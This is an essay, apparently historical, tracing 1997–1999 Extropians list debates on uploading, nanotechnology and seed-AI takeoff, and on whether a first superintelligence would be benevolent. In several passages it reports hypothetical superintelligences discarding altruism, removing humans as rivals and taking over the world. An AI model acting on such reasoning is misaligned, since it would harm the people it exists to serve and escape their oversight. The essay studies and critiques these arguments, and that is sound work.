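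In his reply, Hanson argued that property, contracts and trade would give uploads most of the benefits of cooperation even if they didn't share values. Strong loyalty is common in families and small teams but rare in nations, because keeping everyone's values aligned gets harder as groups grow. He expected copies trained for the same job to cooperate a bit better than strangers, but saw no reason for this closer cooperation to spread to the whole world.

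That is a reasonable answer to the claim that superorganisms would take over an ordinary market. It is a weaker answer to the risk of a revolt, because a family of copies might need to cooperate only once, for long enough to take what it wanted. The best protection in Hanson's scheme is that uploads would own property and lend money to each other, which would give them their own reasons to defend the law. Humans would be safe as long as uploads couldn't cancel their debts to humans without putting their own savings at risk.

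## 1997 to 1998: the Extropians list on what each route requires

Hanson's case for uploads depended on a brain scanner that nobody had built. In April 1998, Tony Csoka asked the Extropians list whether nanotechnology or uploading would come first, and members began arguing about what such a scanner would need.

Anders Sandberg, who studied computer models of the brain in Stockholm, thought uploading would come "a long while" after nanotechnology. He expected uploading to require nanotechnology for computing power, for learning in detail how neurons work, and for the scan itself. He wrote that every theoretically feasible scanning method so far had involved nanosystems. That overlooks Merkle's plan to use knives and electron microscopes, though that plan would have produced only a wiring diagram.

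Dan Clemmensen agreed about the order. Drexler had already worked out the physics of his machines in the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), and Clemmensen thought that far fewer problems remained in nanotechnology than in uploading. He allowed for one exception, in which a superintelligence might emerge unplanned from the internet, as suddenly as water freezes, then finish developing nanotechnology and use it for uploads. To everyone else, the two technologies would seem to arrive together.

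### Sandberg's cryonicist and Leitl's worm

Another member expected uploading to arrive in a sudden burst, after one incredible idea. Sandberg replied with a scenario that takes several years:

- By 2030, nanotechnology has helped neuroscientists understand neurons well enough to simulate them accurately. Some teams have copied the nervous systems of trained *C. elegans*, a tiny nematode worm, into computer models by hand.
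- An engineer invents a good way to take solid matter apart while recording its structure. Everyone in the field realises that this process, combined with existing pattern recognition software, could produce an upload.
- Combining them turns out to be hard. The software has trouble with such large scans, and the disassembler gums up on myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres.
- After a few years the researchers upload a mouse, then a monkey, then a frozen cryonicist who volunteered in his will.
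- His first runs go badly, because the fine-tuning of his serotonin receptors affects his mental state in ways that no animal could have reported. Eventually he appears on CNN and has to answer inane questions.

Uploaders could practise on animals, but those tests might not reveal a problem with serotonin. An uploaded mouse could run its maze correctly and still feel terrible, so the problem might not be discovered until the first person was uploaded.

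A member who signed as Warrl thought the last step might be to join five or six technologies that had all been available for more than a year. Sandberg answered that joining technologies can be very easy, as with computers and telephones, or very hard, as with computers and mechanics in robotics, and that it's nearly impossible to predict which. That unpredictability is a good reason to distrust any date for uploading, including Sandberg's.

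Eugene Leitl, another regular, thought people could start at once. In Leitl's version, a group of researchers had set out in about 1997 to build a realistic computer model of *C. elegans* and would succeed before 2030. Their "Cyberworm" project would combine frozen sections, stains, voltage-sensitive dyes, studies of mutant worms and the worm's nearly complete genome sequence. The worm is so small that a laboratory could freeze it into a glassy solid almost instantly, then repeatedly strip away a thin layer and image the new surface with an atomic force microscope, which scans a sample with a very fine tip. Leitl admitted that immense work remained, but described it as mostly drudgery and "some serious money".

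The worm is a good test of whether anybody can turn a scan into a working model, but a much weaker test of whether anybody can scan something as large as a human brain. In January 1999 Leitl wrote that the microscopes for this were already good enough and the real problem was to automate them and run huge numbers in parallel, which he thought might be harder than inventing a new sensor. His list of ways to do it included nanorobots and parts made of diamond-like materials, and he expected assemblers to supply the computers. He and Sandberg therefore disagreed less than they seemed to, since Leitl could start without nanotechnology but would probably need it to finish.

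### Copying a brain without understanding it

The subject came up again in December 1998, when Hal Finney imagined an upload living among an extended family of its own copies. Billy Brown, a Microsoft-certified systems engineer, objected that copying people would take very advanced nanotechnology and that anyone who had it could do something better than duplicate themselves.

Finney (1998) doubted that uploading required nanotechnology. He suggested that high-resolution magnetic resonance imaging might be enough, or that technicians might freeze the brain, slice it, scan each slice and use software to undo the freezing damage in the data. Leitl liked the slicing method but thought that no magnetic scan could reach the necessary resolution without destroying the brain.

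Brown estimated that simulating all the matter in a brain, without understanding how it works, would take about 10³⁶ operations a second, while reproducing only the brain's processing would take about 10¹⁴. If computers doubled in power every two years, a supercomputer could reproduce the processing by 2010 but could not simulate all the matter until about 2160. Long before then, he argued, people would have tools to study a living brain in detail and would have learned how to redesign it.

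The main attraction of uploading was that it seemed not to require understanding the brain. Hanson had compared it to porting software that the programmer doesn't understand. Brown (1999) challenged this idea in *Paths to Uploading*, arguing that forecasters have to project computers, sensors and knowledge of the brain forward together. A scenario with fantastic computers and the neuroscience of 1999 leaves out everything that neuroscientists would do with those computers in the meantime. For the same reason, he thought that even a cell-by-cell simulation based only on biochemistry was unlikely. By the time anyone could run it, people would understand the brain at least moderately well.

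Brown's argument works very well against simulating every molecule but less well against simulating cells. Sandberg (1999) doubted that single molecules could matter much, because a brain that sensitive would be wildly unstable, and about 100,000 ions move in one ordinary nerve impulse. He estimated that a fair simulation of one cell would take perhaps ten million instructions a second, depending on the detail. For 100 billion neurons, that is 10¹⁸ instructions a second, a hundred times Merkle's cautious figure. By Brown's doubling rule, a supercomputer could run this in about 2037. Brown thought that researchers with good enough tools might need a few decades to work out how the brain functions, so on these numbers the copyists could easily finish first.

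Finney also doubted that being able to upload a mind meant being able to improve it. He compared uploading to copying a Rembrandt, and redesigning a mind to being Rembrandt. Brown had imagined uploads who run several copies of their senses and control hundreds of bodies at once. Finney thought such changes would take a long time even after nanotechnology arrived, though experiments on uploads might help.

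The disagreement between Finney and Brown affects how far anyone could rely on an upload's human motives. If Finney was right, the first uploads would keep their original personalities for a while, whereas Brown's view implied that people would already know how to edit uploads by the time the first ones were made.

Brown was less worried about funding. When another member, Bryan Moss, asked whether anyone would fund research into uploading, Brown pointed out that people were already working hard on computers, scanners and neuroscience for other reasons.

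### The low-tech road

Sandberg had argued in September 1997 that nobody needed to wait for a scanner. Hara Ra, another member, wanted to freeze a brain, take it apart with nanotechnology and start the upload from the data, which would spare the person the disturbance of being half uploaded. Sandberg agreed that this might work but said it required mature nanotechnology and neuroscience. He said people could instead keep adding digital aids to their minds, first through better software and later through direct connections to the brain. He called this "the low-tech road" and said it already worked. If full uploading became possible later, the enhanced person could upload the biological part and carry on.

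On this route, the first upload may not arrive on any particular day. The route is also much easier to start than to finish. A notebook or a search program can make somebody more capable without copying any of their brain, but Sandberg conceded that removing the biological core might be trickier than people thought.

Yudkowsky thought this route was too slow to matter much, because technology improves people, who then improve the technology, and each round takes years. He wrote that surgical methods of raising intelligence would have to begin in infancy to be really effective. A few enhanced people might help write the last lines of an AI, but he expected the AI itself to bring about the singularity, because it could improve itself directly.

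### Seed AI and the sudden jump

Yudkowsky called this kind of AI a *seed AI*, which *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* defines as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. He had announced a half-finished version of the design on 7 September 1998, in *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998). More had provoked the announcement by writing that he had no doubt human-level AI would come, but doubted it would immediately lead to something drastically more intelligent.

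In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) imagined merging the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the computer Deep Blue. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI could also have a part of its mind for code, much as people have a visual cortex for shapes. People write programs without one, which he compared to learning geometry without being able to picture anything.

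He described the AI's progress in terms of its power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw speed of its hardware, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent again.

If each round of self-improvement brings a smaller gain than the last, the process stops at a *bottleneck*. An AI passes what Yudkowsky called the *Transcend Point* when each gain is big enough to produce another at least as big. He guessed that the main bottleneck would be architecture, the overall design of the program. Lenat's Eurisko, the program that designed winning fleets for a war game, could improve its own rules of thumb but couldn't program itself to work in new subjects. An AI that understood architecture could do that, and Yudkowsky expected it to shoot past human ability.

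How far the AI could improve itself would depend partly on how inefficiently its makers had programmed it. If the first version needed a hundred times the power of a human brain, then once it learned to be as efficient as the brain, its old intelligence would take up only 1 percent of its hardware, and it could use the rest to get smarter. But if its programmers were very efficient, the AI might reach human ability on a tenth of a brain's power and have nothing to spare. It could then stay at that level through several improvements in hardware. Yudkowsky thought this could last ten years at most.

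Hanson drew the opposite conclusion from earlier growth in intelligence. Yudkowsky quotes him as arguing that smarter creatures find improvements more easily but use up the easy ones first. Hanson also argued that the whole world economy improves together, rather than one creature improving itself, and that most growth comes from many small improvements.

Yudkowsky saw the history of AI as a few big successes in a "vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, argued that if half a dozen insights account for most of the progress, somebody should be able to write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page should be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, so experts must also know many small things. Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that researchers had found most of the big wins, and had gone on to build Cyc,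 a huge collection of common-sense facts.

Yudkowsky summarized five of the insights in about a line each. For neural nets, the insight was to capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He added that two sentences are enough to state the central idea of general relativity, although understanding them takes years. He wrote that "Lenat's wrong" about Cyc because the project had failed all its major goals.

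The relativity example supports Hanson's view at least as much as Yudkowsky's. If a big insight is useless without years of study, the small things learned in those years are part of what makes it useful. Cyc is weak evidence for either side. It may have failed because hand-written facts are a poor way to store knowledge, even if an intelligent machine needs a lot of it.

They also disagreed about the rise of modern humans, which Yudkowsky thought was a sharp jump. Hanson replied that it had changed the rate of growth without suddenly increasing the amount of anything. The number of Cro-Magnons (early modern humans in Europe), he said, hadn't risen a hundredfold in a few years. He accepted that growth might speed up again, but said this was a long way from "AI gods in a few weeks".

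Yudkowsky answered that people had never been able to improve their own intelligence in the way a seed AI would. Evolution made people smarter, and smarter people built cultures, but the cultures didn't redesign the brain. Hanson thought cultures did improve themselves, since adults can choose what to teach the young. The answer depends largely on whether intelligence means what one brain can do alone or what a whole society can do. If it means the second, people have been improving their own intelligence for thousands of years, so far without an intelligence explosion.

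Hanson finally listed about ten other kinds of growth, including cities, scientific progress and computer learning programs, and asked which ones Yudkowsky would accept as comparisons. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied, saying that he had a design and didn't need analogies. Nobody had built the design, so Hanson had little to check.

### Flat or sharp?

On 24 September, Hanson tried to turn the argument into equations. He wrote P for power, O for optimisation (Yudkowsky's new word for efficiency) and I for intelligence. If the AI spends all its time on one of them, that one grows at a rate that depends on all three:

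P′ = A(P, O, I)  or  O′ = B(P, O, I)  or  I′ = C(P, O, I)

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had listed a breakthrough as a possibility without arguing that it was likely. Yudkowsky accepted the equations, with a quibble, and said that for any reasonable function f, the solution of y′ = f(y) is either flat or sharp, meaning that improvements either peter out or keep producing more improvements.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is tempting. Suppose the AI's first round of work on itself adds one point of intelligence, and each later round adds a fixed multiple of the round before:

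| Each round's gain, compared with the last | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 2 points |
| 0.9 times | 10 points |
| 0.99 times | 100 points |
| 1 times or more | No limit |

A small change in the multiple can make the difference between modest improvement and endless improvement. But the table measures progress in rounds, and a round could take a minute or a year. If each gain is 1.1 times the last, gains double about every seven rounds, which could take seven minutes or seven years. Yudkowsky had allowed that the jump might be slow enough for people to watch. The multiple also needn't stay fixed, and it will fall if the AI makes the easy improvements first, as Hanson expected.

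Yudkowsky's general claim about y′ = f(y) is false if "sharp" means sudden. His own equation for ordinary technological progress, t′ = t, has that form but gives steady exponential growth. Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if its rate rises faster than in proportion to the current level. Yudkowsky thought this would happen once technology could increase intelligence, and proposed t′ = eᵗ, which does reach infinity in a finite time. But he chose that equation because it seemed more realistic to him, without measurements to support it. He quoted a similar objection from Hanson, that the world had long had positive feedback without any such break. The two were still arguing about this in 2008.

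### Which piece comes last?

Most of these people thought computers would be powerful enough before anyone knew what to run on them. They disagreed about what else would be missing and for how long.

| Member | What holds things up | Expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Neuroscience and scanning, which both need nanotechnology | Digital aids, then nanotechnology, then uploads some years after 2030 |
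| Leitl | Making existing scanners work on a huge scale | A simulated worm before 2030 and uploads in a few decades, unless a dangerous AI comes first |
| Finney | Understanding minds well enough to change them | Uploads, perhaps without advanced nanotechnology, then redesigned minds much later |
| Brown | Knowledge of the brain, which improves along with computers and sensors | Many other changes before uploads |
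| Yudkowsky | A few big insights into AI design | Seed AI, then nanotechnology very soon afterwards |
| Hanson | A great many small insights into AI | Uploads before designed AI, as he had argued in 1994, and no sudden jump |

People will have some time to adjust if hardware comes last, but if a scanner or an insight comes last, powerful computers will already exist, as in Hanson's 1994 scenario. In January 1999, Yudkowsky agreed with Brown that AI software would take longer than hardware. Hanson had used the same assumption to argue for uploads, while Yudkowsky and Brown used it to argue that a seed AI could take off very quickly.

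Brown didn't think this was inevitable, or even the most likely outcome. He thought it would require, among other things, that somebody write an AI that programs as well as a person, on hardware much faster than the human mind, before efforts to enhance human intelligence had got very far. He guessed that such hardware would arrive between 2010 and 2020. If seed AI proved relatively easy, he expected one to become superintelligent between 2010 and 2030. Sandberg asked why there would be only one, since laboratories, companies and governments around the world would all be working on them. His objection is fair if the AIs take years to improve, but if one of them needs only days, as Brown thought possible, the others may not catch up in time.

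By comparison, Yudkowsky said in June 1999 that 2040 sounded about right for uploading one person. Leitl wanted uploads to come first but feared they wouldn't. In the January message where he called the microscopes good enough, he warned that an AI evolved inside a computer would need far less computing power and knowledge than an upload. He thought all of humanity could "jump off the cliff" if somebody was foolish enough to grow one before most people could upload.

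## 1999: den Otter and Yudkowsky on which first mind to trust

Leitl wanted uploads to come first but had no plan for arranging it. Another list member, who signed himself den Otter and wrote from a Dutch address, proposed one on 22 July 1999. He said people should concentrate on uploading and, once it worked, upload everyone in the project at the same time. Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI as soon as possible, which den Otter called "reckless to the point of being suicidal."

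The two argued about this for the next two weeks, mostly in a thread called "IA vs. AI". They agreed that the first superhuman mind could do as it liked with everybody else, and that a designed AI would be easier to make than an upload. But den Otter concluded that somebody had to hold AI back, while Yudkowsky concluded that there was no time to wait for anything else.

### Why everyone at once

Den Otter's plan grew out of an argument in March. List members called a superintelligence a "Power", and den Otter considered any Power other than himself an unacceptable threat, because he would be completely at its mercy. He didn't care whether it had started as a program or a person. He wrote that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could become a Power himself.

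Michael Lorrey, another member, pointed out that if nobody may let anybody else go first, nobody will ever upload. Yudkowsky added that the first upload would probably take a huge organisation, which would choose somebody known for being unselfish. He thought den Otter had almost no chance of paying for it alone, and that if den Otter did manage it, somebody would get scared and nuke his laboratories.

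Uploading a whole group at once would, in theory, avoid Lorrey's objection, because nobody would have a head start. Den Otter said the group could have 600 members or 6,000, with good security to stop anyone from ascending early. Yudkowsky asked how he would keep so many minds at the same level while they made themselves smarter. Den Otter suggested that AIs without consciousness might manage it for a while, but admitted that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself," which would leave the members to bargain or fight.

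Brown still thought uploading was much harder than its supporters realised, and recommended a gradual route much like Sandberg's, starting with brain implants. Den Otter fully agreed. He had used "uploading" to mean the entire range of brain enhancements, and he disliked scanning because it would only make a copy of him. He accepted that uploading was presumably harder than AI, but thought this was why people should put more effort into it and discourage anyone from building conscious machines.

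On 23 July Paul Hughes (not the bioethicist who argued with Hanson) gave the thread its name with *IA vs. AI was* (Hughes 1999). He agreed with den Otter and complained that supporters of intelligence amplification seemed to be a minority among Extropians. He thought little of Moravec and Minsky, whom most of the list treated as heroes. Minsky's behaviour at the third Extropian conference had helped convince him that many AI researchers did not have people's best interests in mind.

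### Yudkowsky's four dates

Yudkowsky replied within an hour, called synchronised uploading "a suggestion bordering on the absurd", and listed four dates. He marked each one CRNS, which he had spelled out in June as "Current-Rate No-Singularity time". A CRNS date is when something would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and no singularity interrupted it.

Yudkowsky assumed that den Otter would have to hold off everything else until ordinary people could upload. Den Otter answered that he needed to wait only for the first wave of uploads, in 2040. He wrote that anyone serious about survival had to be in that wave, and so should "be sure to get rich".

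| Technology | CRNS date | Years to hold it back, by Yudkowsky's count | Years to hold it back, by den Otter's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology (to prevent a war) | 2015 | 45 | 25 |
| Transhuman AI | 2020 | 40 | 20 |
| Uploading, for a few | 2040 | 20 | 0 |
| Uploading, for the average person | 2060 | 0 | not needed |

Den Otter's correction is fair. A plan for a few rich people in 2040 is easier to carry out than a plan for everyone in 2060, but other people have much less reason to help with it. Twenty years is also a long time to stop everyone in the world from writing a program, though den Otter called this "still very hard, but feasible".

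He also noticed that Yudkowsky's dates were a problem for his own argument. If nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky thought, the five years between 2015 and 2020 gave people ample time to destroy civilisation before any AI could prevent it.

Two days later another member, Clark (1999), objected to the gap between nanotechnology and uploading in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*. He thought uploading would be fairly straightforward once nanotechnology existed. He couldn't see why the average person should then have to wait another twenty years, since third graders already got computers for their birthdays that only huge government agencies could once afford.

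Leitl (1999) disagreed in a reply with the same title. He had already warned that breeding an AI would be easier than making an upload, and he expected nanotechnology to supply ideal computers for it. An uploader would have to vitrify a brain with very little damage and then take it apart, or run between a million and a billion tiny machines inside a living head. Leitl thought uploading would be hard for people but trivial for an AI, which would probably have no interest in "doing our housework for us."

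### Would a superintelligence want company?

Den Otter distrusted AI because of a theory about what any rational superintelligence would do. Evolution gave people altruism, honour and friendship, he argued, because people are weak and have to cooperate. A superintelligence would be strong enough to manage alone, so it would get rid of these "handicaps" if it ever had them. It would then remove humans, because they use resources and might one day produce a rival. He invited Yudkowsky to compare this with how much respect people have for ants.

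More had only just started reading the thread, and this puzzled him. He wrote that by the same reasoning, adults should keep children ignorant, because educated children become competitors. He didn't see a richer Africa as a threat to Europe and America, because Africans would produce more ideas, goods and services for everyone. He argued that a superintelligence that helped humans upload would likewise gain more people to trade with. He thought that only an omnipotent being could do without trade, and that omnipotence was a fantasy best left to religions.

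Den Otter replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to be omnipotent to manage without others. If it meets an obstacle, it can build more computing hardware or try new ways of thinking. It won't die, so it can take its time, and if it feels lonely it can edit out the feeling. He concluded that other minds would be worth nothing to it. They might also want to harm it, and they would certainly use some of the available resources, so he put their value at minus one.

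Yudkowsky mostly accepted this, though he disagreed with den Otter about nearly everything else. He also told another member, Phil Osborn, that cooperation has no inherent efficiencies, because two similar minds must duplicate some processing.

More was right that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the better one can then concentrate on what it does best. But his argument assumes that the weaker side gets to keep its property. Suppose a human with some land and energy can produce one unit a day of something a Power wants, and the Power could produce a thousand with the same resources. The Power would gain at most one unit a day by trading with the human, but a thousand by taking the resources. Hanson dealt with this problem by having uploads rely on the same laws and banks as humans. More conceded that some superintelligences might want to wipe people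 out, and agreed that it made sense to deal with them from a position of strength. He too preferred augmenting humans to building independent AIs, and wrote that he wanted to *become* something better rather than be replaced by it.

More awkwardly for den Otter, his theory also applies to uploads. If any rational superintelligence removes its rivals, each member of his group should expect whoever gets ahead to turn on the others. Den Otter thought they would more likely compromise. That is possible, since none of them would start out much stronger than the rest, but several AIs that started together could compromise for the same reason. The balance of power in his scenario would protect the members only while they remained about equally strong.

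### Simple altruists and messy humans

Yudkowsky answered on 28 July that den Otter had kept one human emotion while throwing out all the others. He agreed that a superintelligence would lose bonding, honour and love, but wrote that "Altruism is the default state of intelligence" and that selfishness takes extra work to build.

By altruism he didn't mean kindness. He meant making the correct choice, whatever that turns out to be. His argument went roughly like this:

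1. A mind that chooses between options needs to assume only that some choices are better than others. It can start without any particular goal and try to find out which choices those are.
2. A selfish mind needs an additional assumption, that one being in the universe (itself) matters more than all the rest.
3. Occam's razor favours the theory with fewer assumptions, so a rational mind will drop the additional one unless it finds evidence for it.

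He gave power as an example. A selfish mind tries to increase its own power. A simpler rule would be to increase the power of anyone who shares its goal, including but not favoring the mind itself.

Den Otter said this was common sense and that Yudkowsky should stop calling it altruism. He also argued that every mind has to want to survive, because a dead mind can't achieve anything. Yudkowsky replied on 1 August that survival helps with most goals but not all. His example was somebody who wants to maximise human pleasure and might sensibly die in a raid on the "Luddite Anti-Wireheading Headquarters". (Wireheading means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly.) Den Otter answered that people pursue goals because success feels good, so the sensible plan is to stay alive and enjoy as much pleasure as possible, which he called "a *very safe bet*".

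Yudkowsky was right that a designed mind doesn't have to be selfish, but an unselfish mind isn't necessarily good for people. A machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would give itself no special importance, but it might still take apart the Earth to build more computers. It would also have a reason to protect itself, because surviving would help it calculate pi. Yudkowsky's version avoids this only under three assumptions, none of which Occam's razor establishes: that there is a correct answer to the question of what to do, that a superintelligence would find it, and that people would like it.

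Yudkowsky knew that people might not like the answer. He guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that superintelligences would be benevolent. Four days later he explained that his estimate was 30 percent on some days and 10 or 70 on others, so he might as well split the difference. He found the evidence from the sky contradictory. If older civilisations had produced hungry Powers, these should already have eaten the Earth, and if they had produced helpful ones, robots should have arrived to help. Den Otter suggested that humans might simply be the first intelligent species, but Yudkowsky was 95 percent certain they weren't. His 50 percent figure therefore mostly reflected uncertainty.

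Yudkowsky was more confident about the weaknesses of human minds. He argued that they are messy and did not evolve to cope with changes to their basic design, so an upload that tried to make itself smarter would run a much higher risk of going destructively insane. Even from a purely selfish point of view, he would rather trust an AI than an upload or himself. The AI he had in mind was Elisson, which he was designing in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In March he had said he would trust no mind unless he could see its source code.

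To reduce the risk, den Otter suggested that the uploaders practise on a dog, a dolphin and a monkey. He also thought it would be easy to find "clueless" human volunteers, such as gamers who wanted to enter the ultimate game. Afterwards an upload could run slow copies of himself, try out changes on them, then delete the copies or merge with them. When Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind, den Otter suggested removing their free will. His willingness to treat even his own copies this way weakens the case that human motives make uploads safe.

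Yudkowsky's point about redesign is strong, but it applies only to uploads who redesign themselves. In June he had written that the first upload would bring about a singularity almost automatically, because its makers could speed it up. Running an ordinary human mind faster doesn't require redesigning it. A sped-up upload might still go mad from isolation or abuse its position, but these are familiar human failings, and its makers could watch for some of them.

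Yudkowsky was also comparing real human minds with an AI that nobody had built. Den Otter was sure that the program would have bugs, which might grow in unpredictable ways once the AI began to rewrite itself. Seeing the source code helps only until then, since a seed AI was supposed to replace its code with something beyond human ability.

Yudkowsky, then 19, said his first allegiance was not to humanity and that it wasn't his job to care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them. He said he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right" and would leave it to the first superintelligences to work out what that was. He later rejected these views, and in a 2004 message he said he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences).

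### Ten percent against one percent

On 25 July Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter with a calculation, which Hughes quoted the next day:

- There were about six billion people in the world, so the chance that den Otter in particular would be among the first six to upload was one in a billion.
- An extremely optimistic estimate of that chance was 1 percent.
- An extremely pessimistic estimate of the chance that AIs would be benevolent was 10 percent.
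- "Therefore it's 10 times better to concentrate on AI."

Hughes accepted the figures for uploading but asked why anyone should expect benevolent AIs. Den Otter said he had never limited the group to six. He added that a machine that kills its user nine times out of ten isn't very appealing, and Yudkowsky replied that den Otter was offering him something worse.

The 10 percent and the 1 percent measure different things. The first is the chance of a good outcome for everybody, den Otter included. The second is the chance that one man gets a place in the first group. To compare them fairly, den Otter would also have to count the cases in which he misses the first group and the uploads treat him well anyway. Suppose the first uploads are no more likely to be benevolent than an AI, at 10 percent. Then his chance of a good outcome, if uploading comes first, is

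0.01 + (0.99 × 0.10) = 0.109

or about 11 percent, slightly better than with AI. This generously assumes that anyone in the first group comes through it safely. But Yudkowsky's tenfold advantage has gone.

Yudkowsky had good reason to include those cases. In the same exchange he said that if the first uploads were charitable, being in the second wave would be much safer. In March he had gone further, saying there was effectively no chance that some people would transcend with their selves intact while the rest died, because anyone whose self had survived wouldn't kill everyone else.

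Den Otter made a better argument for uploads in general. If their personalities survive uploading, he argued, the fanatical altruists among them will protect ordinary humans, and the others probably won't risk a war over it. If their personalities don't survive, humanity is no worse off than it would be with an AI. He estimated that everyone would have a better than 10 percent chance of survival and that members of the project would have up to 50 percent. These numbers are guesses, and the first case depends on the altruists being strong enough to protect anyone, but the argument gives reason to think that uploads are at least as safe as an AI whose motives nobody can predict.

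Yudkowsky thought their personalities would probably not survive. His main objection, though, was that den Otter had compared the outcomes without considering how likely anyone was to reach them, since something else might destroy the world first. On 1 August he seemed to put his own chance of finishing an AI before nanotechnology arrived at thirty-something percent. If it was 35 percent, his pessimistic 10 percent chance that the AI would be benevolent gives 3.5 percent overall. With a corresponding figure of 11 percent, uploading would need about a 32 percent chance of arriving in time to do equally well, which is almost as high as AI's. He thought it had practically no chance of that.

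### The war that had to come second

Yudkowsky explained his method in another message on 1 August. He tried to predict what would happen, and in what order, if he did nothing, and then pushed as hard as he could for the first thing he wanted. He expected a nanotechnological war, then AI, then uploading, so he pushed for AI. If he had expected uploading before AI, he wrote, he would have been "a big uploading fan" and treated AI as a toy.

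He had been giving dates for the war since at least March. His estimates then were:

| | Earliest | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological war | 2003 | before 2015 |
| Seed AI | 2006 | 2020 |
| First human to become a Power | 2025 | 2040 |

The war comes first in both columns, so Yudkowsky's plan could work only if AI arrived early or the war came late. He gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival.

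Den Otter thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating. He argued that nobody had fought a nuclear war in the more than fifty years that nuclear weapons had existed, and that terrorists had not used nuclear or biological weapons. (He was wrong about biological weapons. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon gave about 750 people salmonella by contaminating salad bars.) He also argued that even a full nuclear war would leave most people alive, while a malevolent AI would kill everyone.

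Yudkowsky answered that nuclear weapons were unusually easy to live with. Only two countries had enough to damage the planet. Arsenals took years to build, so rivals had time to notice and respond, and the bombs didn't copy themselves. With advanced nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory could go from a single working device to a complete arsenal in hours. There would be too many possible attackers for a balance of power, and whoever struck first might win.

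Many people who worried about nanotechnology feared "gray goo", self-copying machines that get loose by accident and eat everything. Den Otter thought people could trick, avoid or destroy it. Yudkowsky was more worried about weapons that people build on purpose. He thought that people always use technologies with military potential. That is too strong, since no country had used a hydrogen bomb in a war, but a much weaker claim is enough for his argument, because if thousands of people can each destroy the world, only one of them has to do it.

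Hughes had asked why people shouldn't start an open-source nanotechnology project, like the one Yudkowsky wanted for AI, to keep the technology out of the hands of secretive governments and companies. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, this would make things worse by giving the weapons to more people. The same objection could be made to publishing the code of a seed AI. Yudkowsky answered that an AI, unlike a weapon, "can have a conscience", and that once one AI had taken off, nobody else's would matter. He pictured a worldwide computer network, some open-source AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor internet security, and wrote at the end of August that the whole thing would be over before anyone had time to panic.

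This fear also explains why Yudkowsky wouldn't accept a delay. Den Otter had joked that stopping him from writing an AI wouldn't be hard. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would do it, but said somebody else would write the AI a few years later, and the world would have had more time to blow itself up in the meantime. He compared this to steering a car by shooting out the tyres. When den Otter accused him of punching holes in a sinking ship instead of building a life raft, Yudkowsky said he liked the metaphor. He wrote that there was no life raft, so people should punch the holes and "hope we can breathe water," and den Otter replied that he should grow some gills first.

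Hurrying makes sense if waiting is more dangerous. Yudkowsky argued in detail that waiting was dangerous but treated the danger from hurrying as fixed. He told den Otter that the probability of a friendly superintelligence was "absolute", so nobody could improve it by being careful. Yet in the same message he said he knew how to program altruism into an AI. If designers can affect an AI's motives at all, extra years have some value, which depends on how quickly the designers are learning.

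### The missing 2040

Den Otter had pointed out that people would struggle to hold back AI until 2040. On 1 August Yudkowsky finally gave his source for that date, Merkle's 1989 report on mapping the brain, which he said gave the figure as "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040".

Den Otter read the report and wrote on 5 August that he couldn't find the quotation, and that Merkle's forecast of ten to twenty years didn't include nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology in 2015, and had just predicted that nearly everything Drexler wrote about would follow within a year of the first assembler. Den Otter asked how that fitted with a 25-year wait for uploading. If uploading then took another 20 years to reach the public, he wrote, progress would be slowing down, and perhaps the result would be an "anti-singularity".

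Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, "You're right. Interesting." He now saw that Merkle had proposed a wiring diagram, which he thought would be a useful hint for AI researchers but wouldn't preserve a mind. He still seemed to remember an estimate of 2040 for uploading without nanotechnology, but he couldn't find it. In March, though, he had given the same year as the realistic date for the first human Power and said that this would take incredibly sophisticated nanotechnology.

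Den Otter's discovery didn't give him an earlier date for a working upload, because Merkle hadn't set any date for one. Den Otter objected to scanning anyway.

Yudkowsky then explained that he had based his dates on the current rate of progress. He expected everything to move faster once nanotechnology existed, so he introduced a second scale, NRNS, which starts at the first assembler and again assumes no singularity.

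| Development | Time after the first assembler (NRNS) | Date, if the first assembler arrives in January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Military attack goo | 3 months | April 2015 |
| Spaceships | 6 months | July 2015 |
| Defences against accidental gray goo | 1 year | January 2016 |
| A working lunar colony | 2 years | January 2017 |
| Uploading | 4 years | January 2019 |
| Uploading without damage to the brain, at the local supermarket | about 6 years | January 2021 |

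On 1 August, Yudkowsky said that no amount of optimism or plotting could get uploading ahead of AI, because the gap was too large. Four days later, he gave numbers that reversed the order, with uploading in 2019 and AI in 2020.

But the comparison mixes the two scales. The 2020 date for AI assumes the current rate of progress. Yudkowsky gave no NRNS date for AI, but it would almost certainly have been earlier. He had already told den Otter that by the time anybody could run thousands of uploads on one supercomputer, computers would be so powerful that Lenat could rerun Eurisko and get a superintelligence. Even "*spreadsheet* programs would Transcend". If nanocomputers came within a year of the first assembler, as he expected of nearly all Drexler's designs, AI might arrive in about 2016, still first but by about three years instead of twenty.

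It might be the wrong sort of AI, however, because very fast computers would favour the kind Leitl feared, bred by trial and error. Nobody would have designed such a mind's motives, and people could learn little about them by reading its code. Yudkowsky trusted an AI over a human mainly because its makers could design its motives and people could learn about them from its code. So his case for AI was strongest if AI arrived before nanotechnology, because Elisson would have fewer rivals and its makers would have had to understand what they were building.

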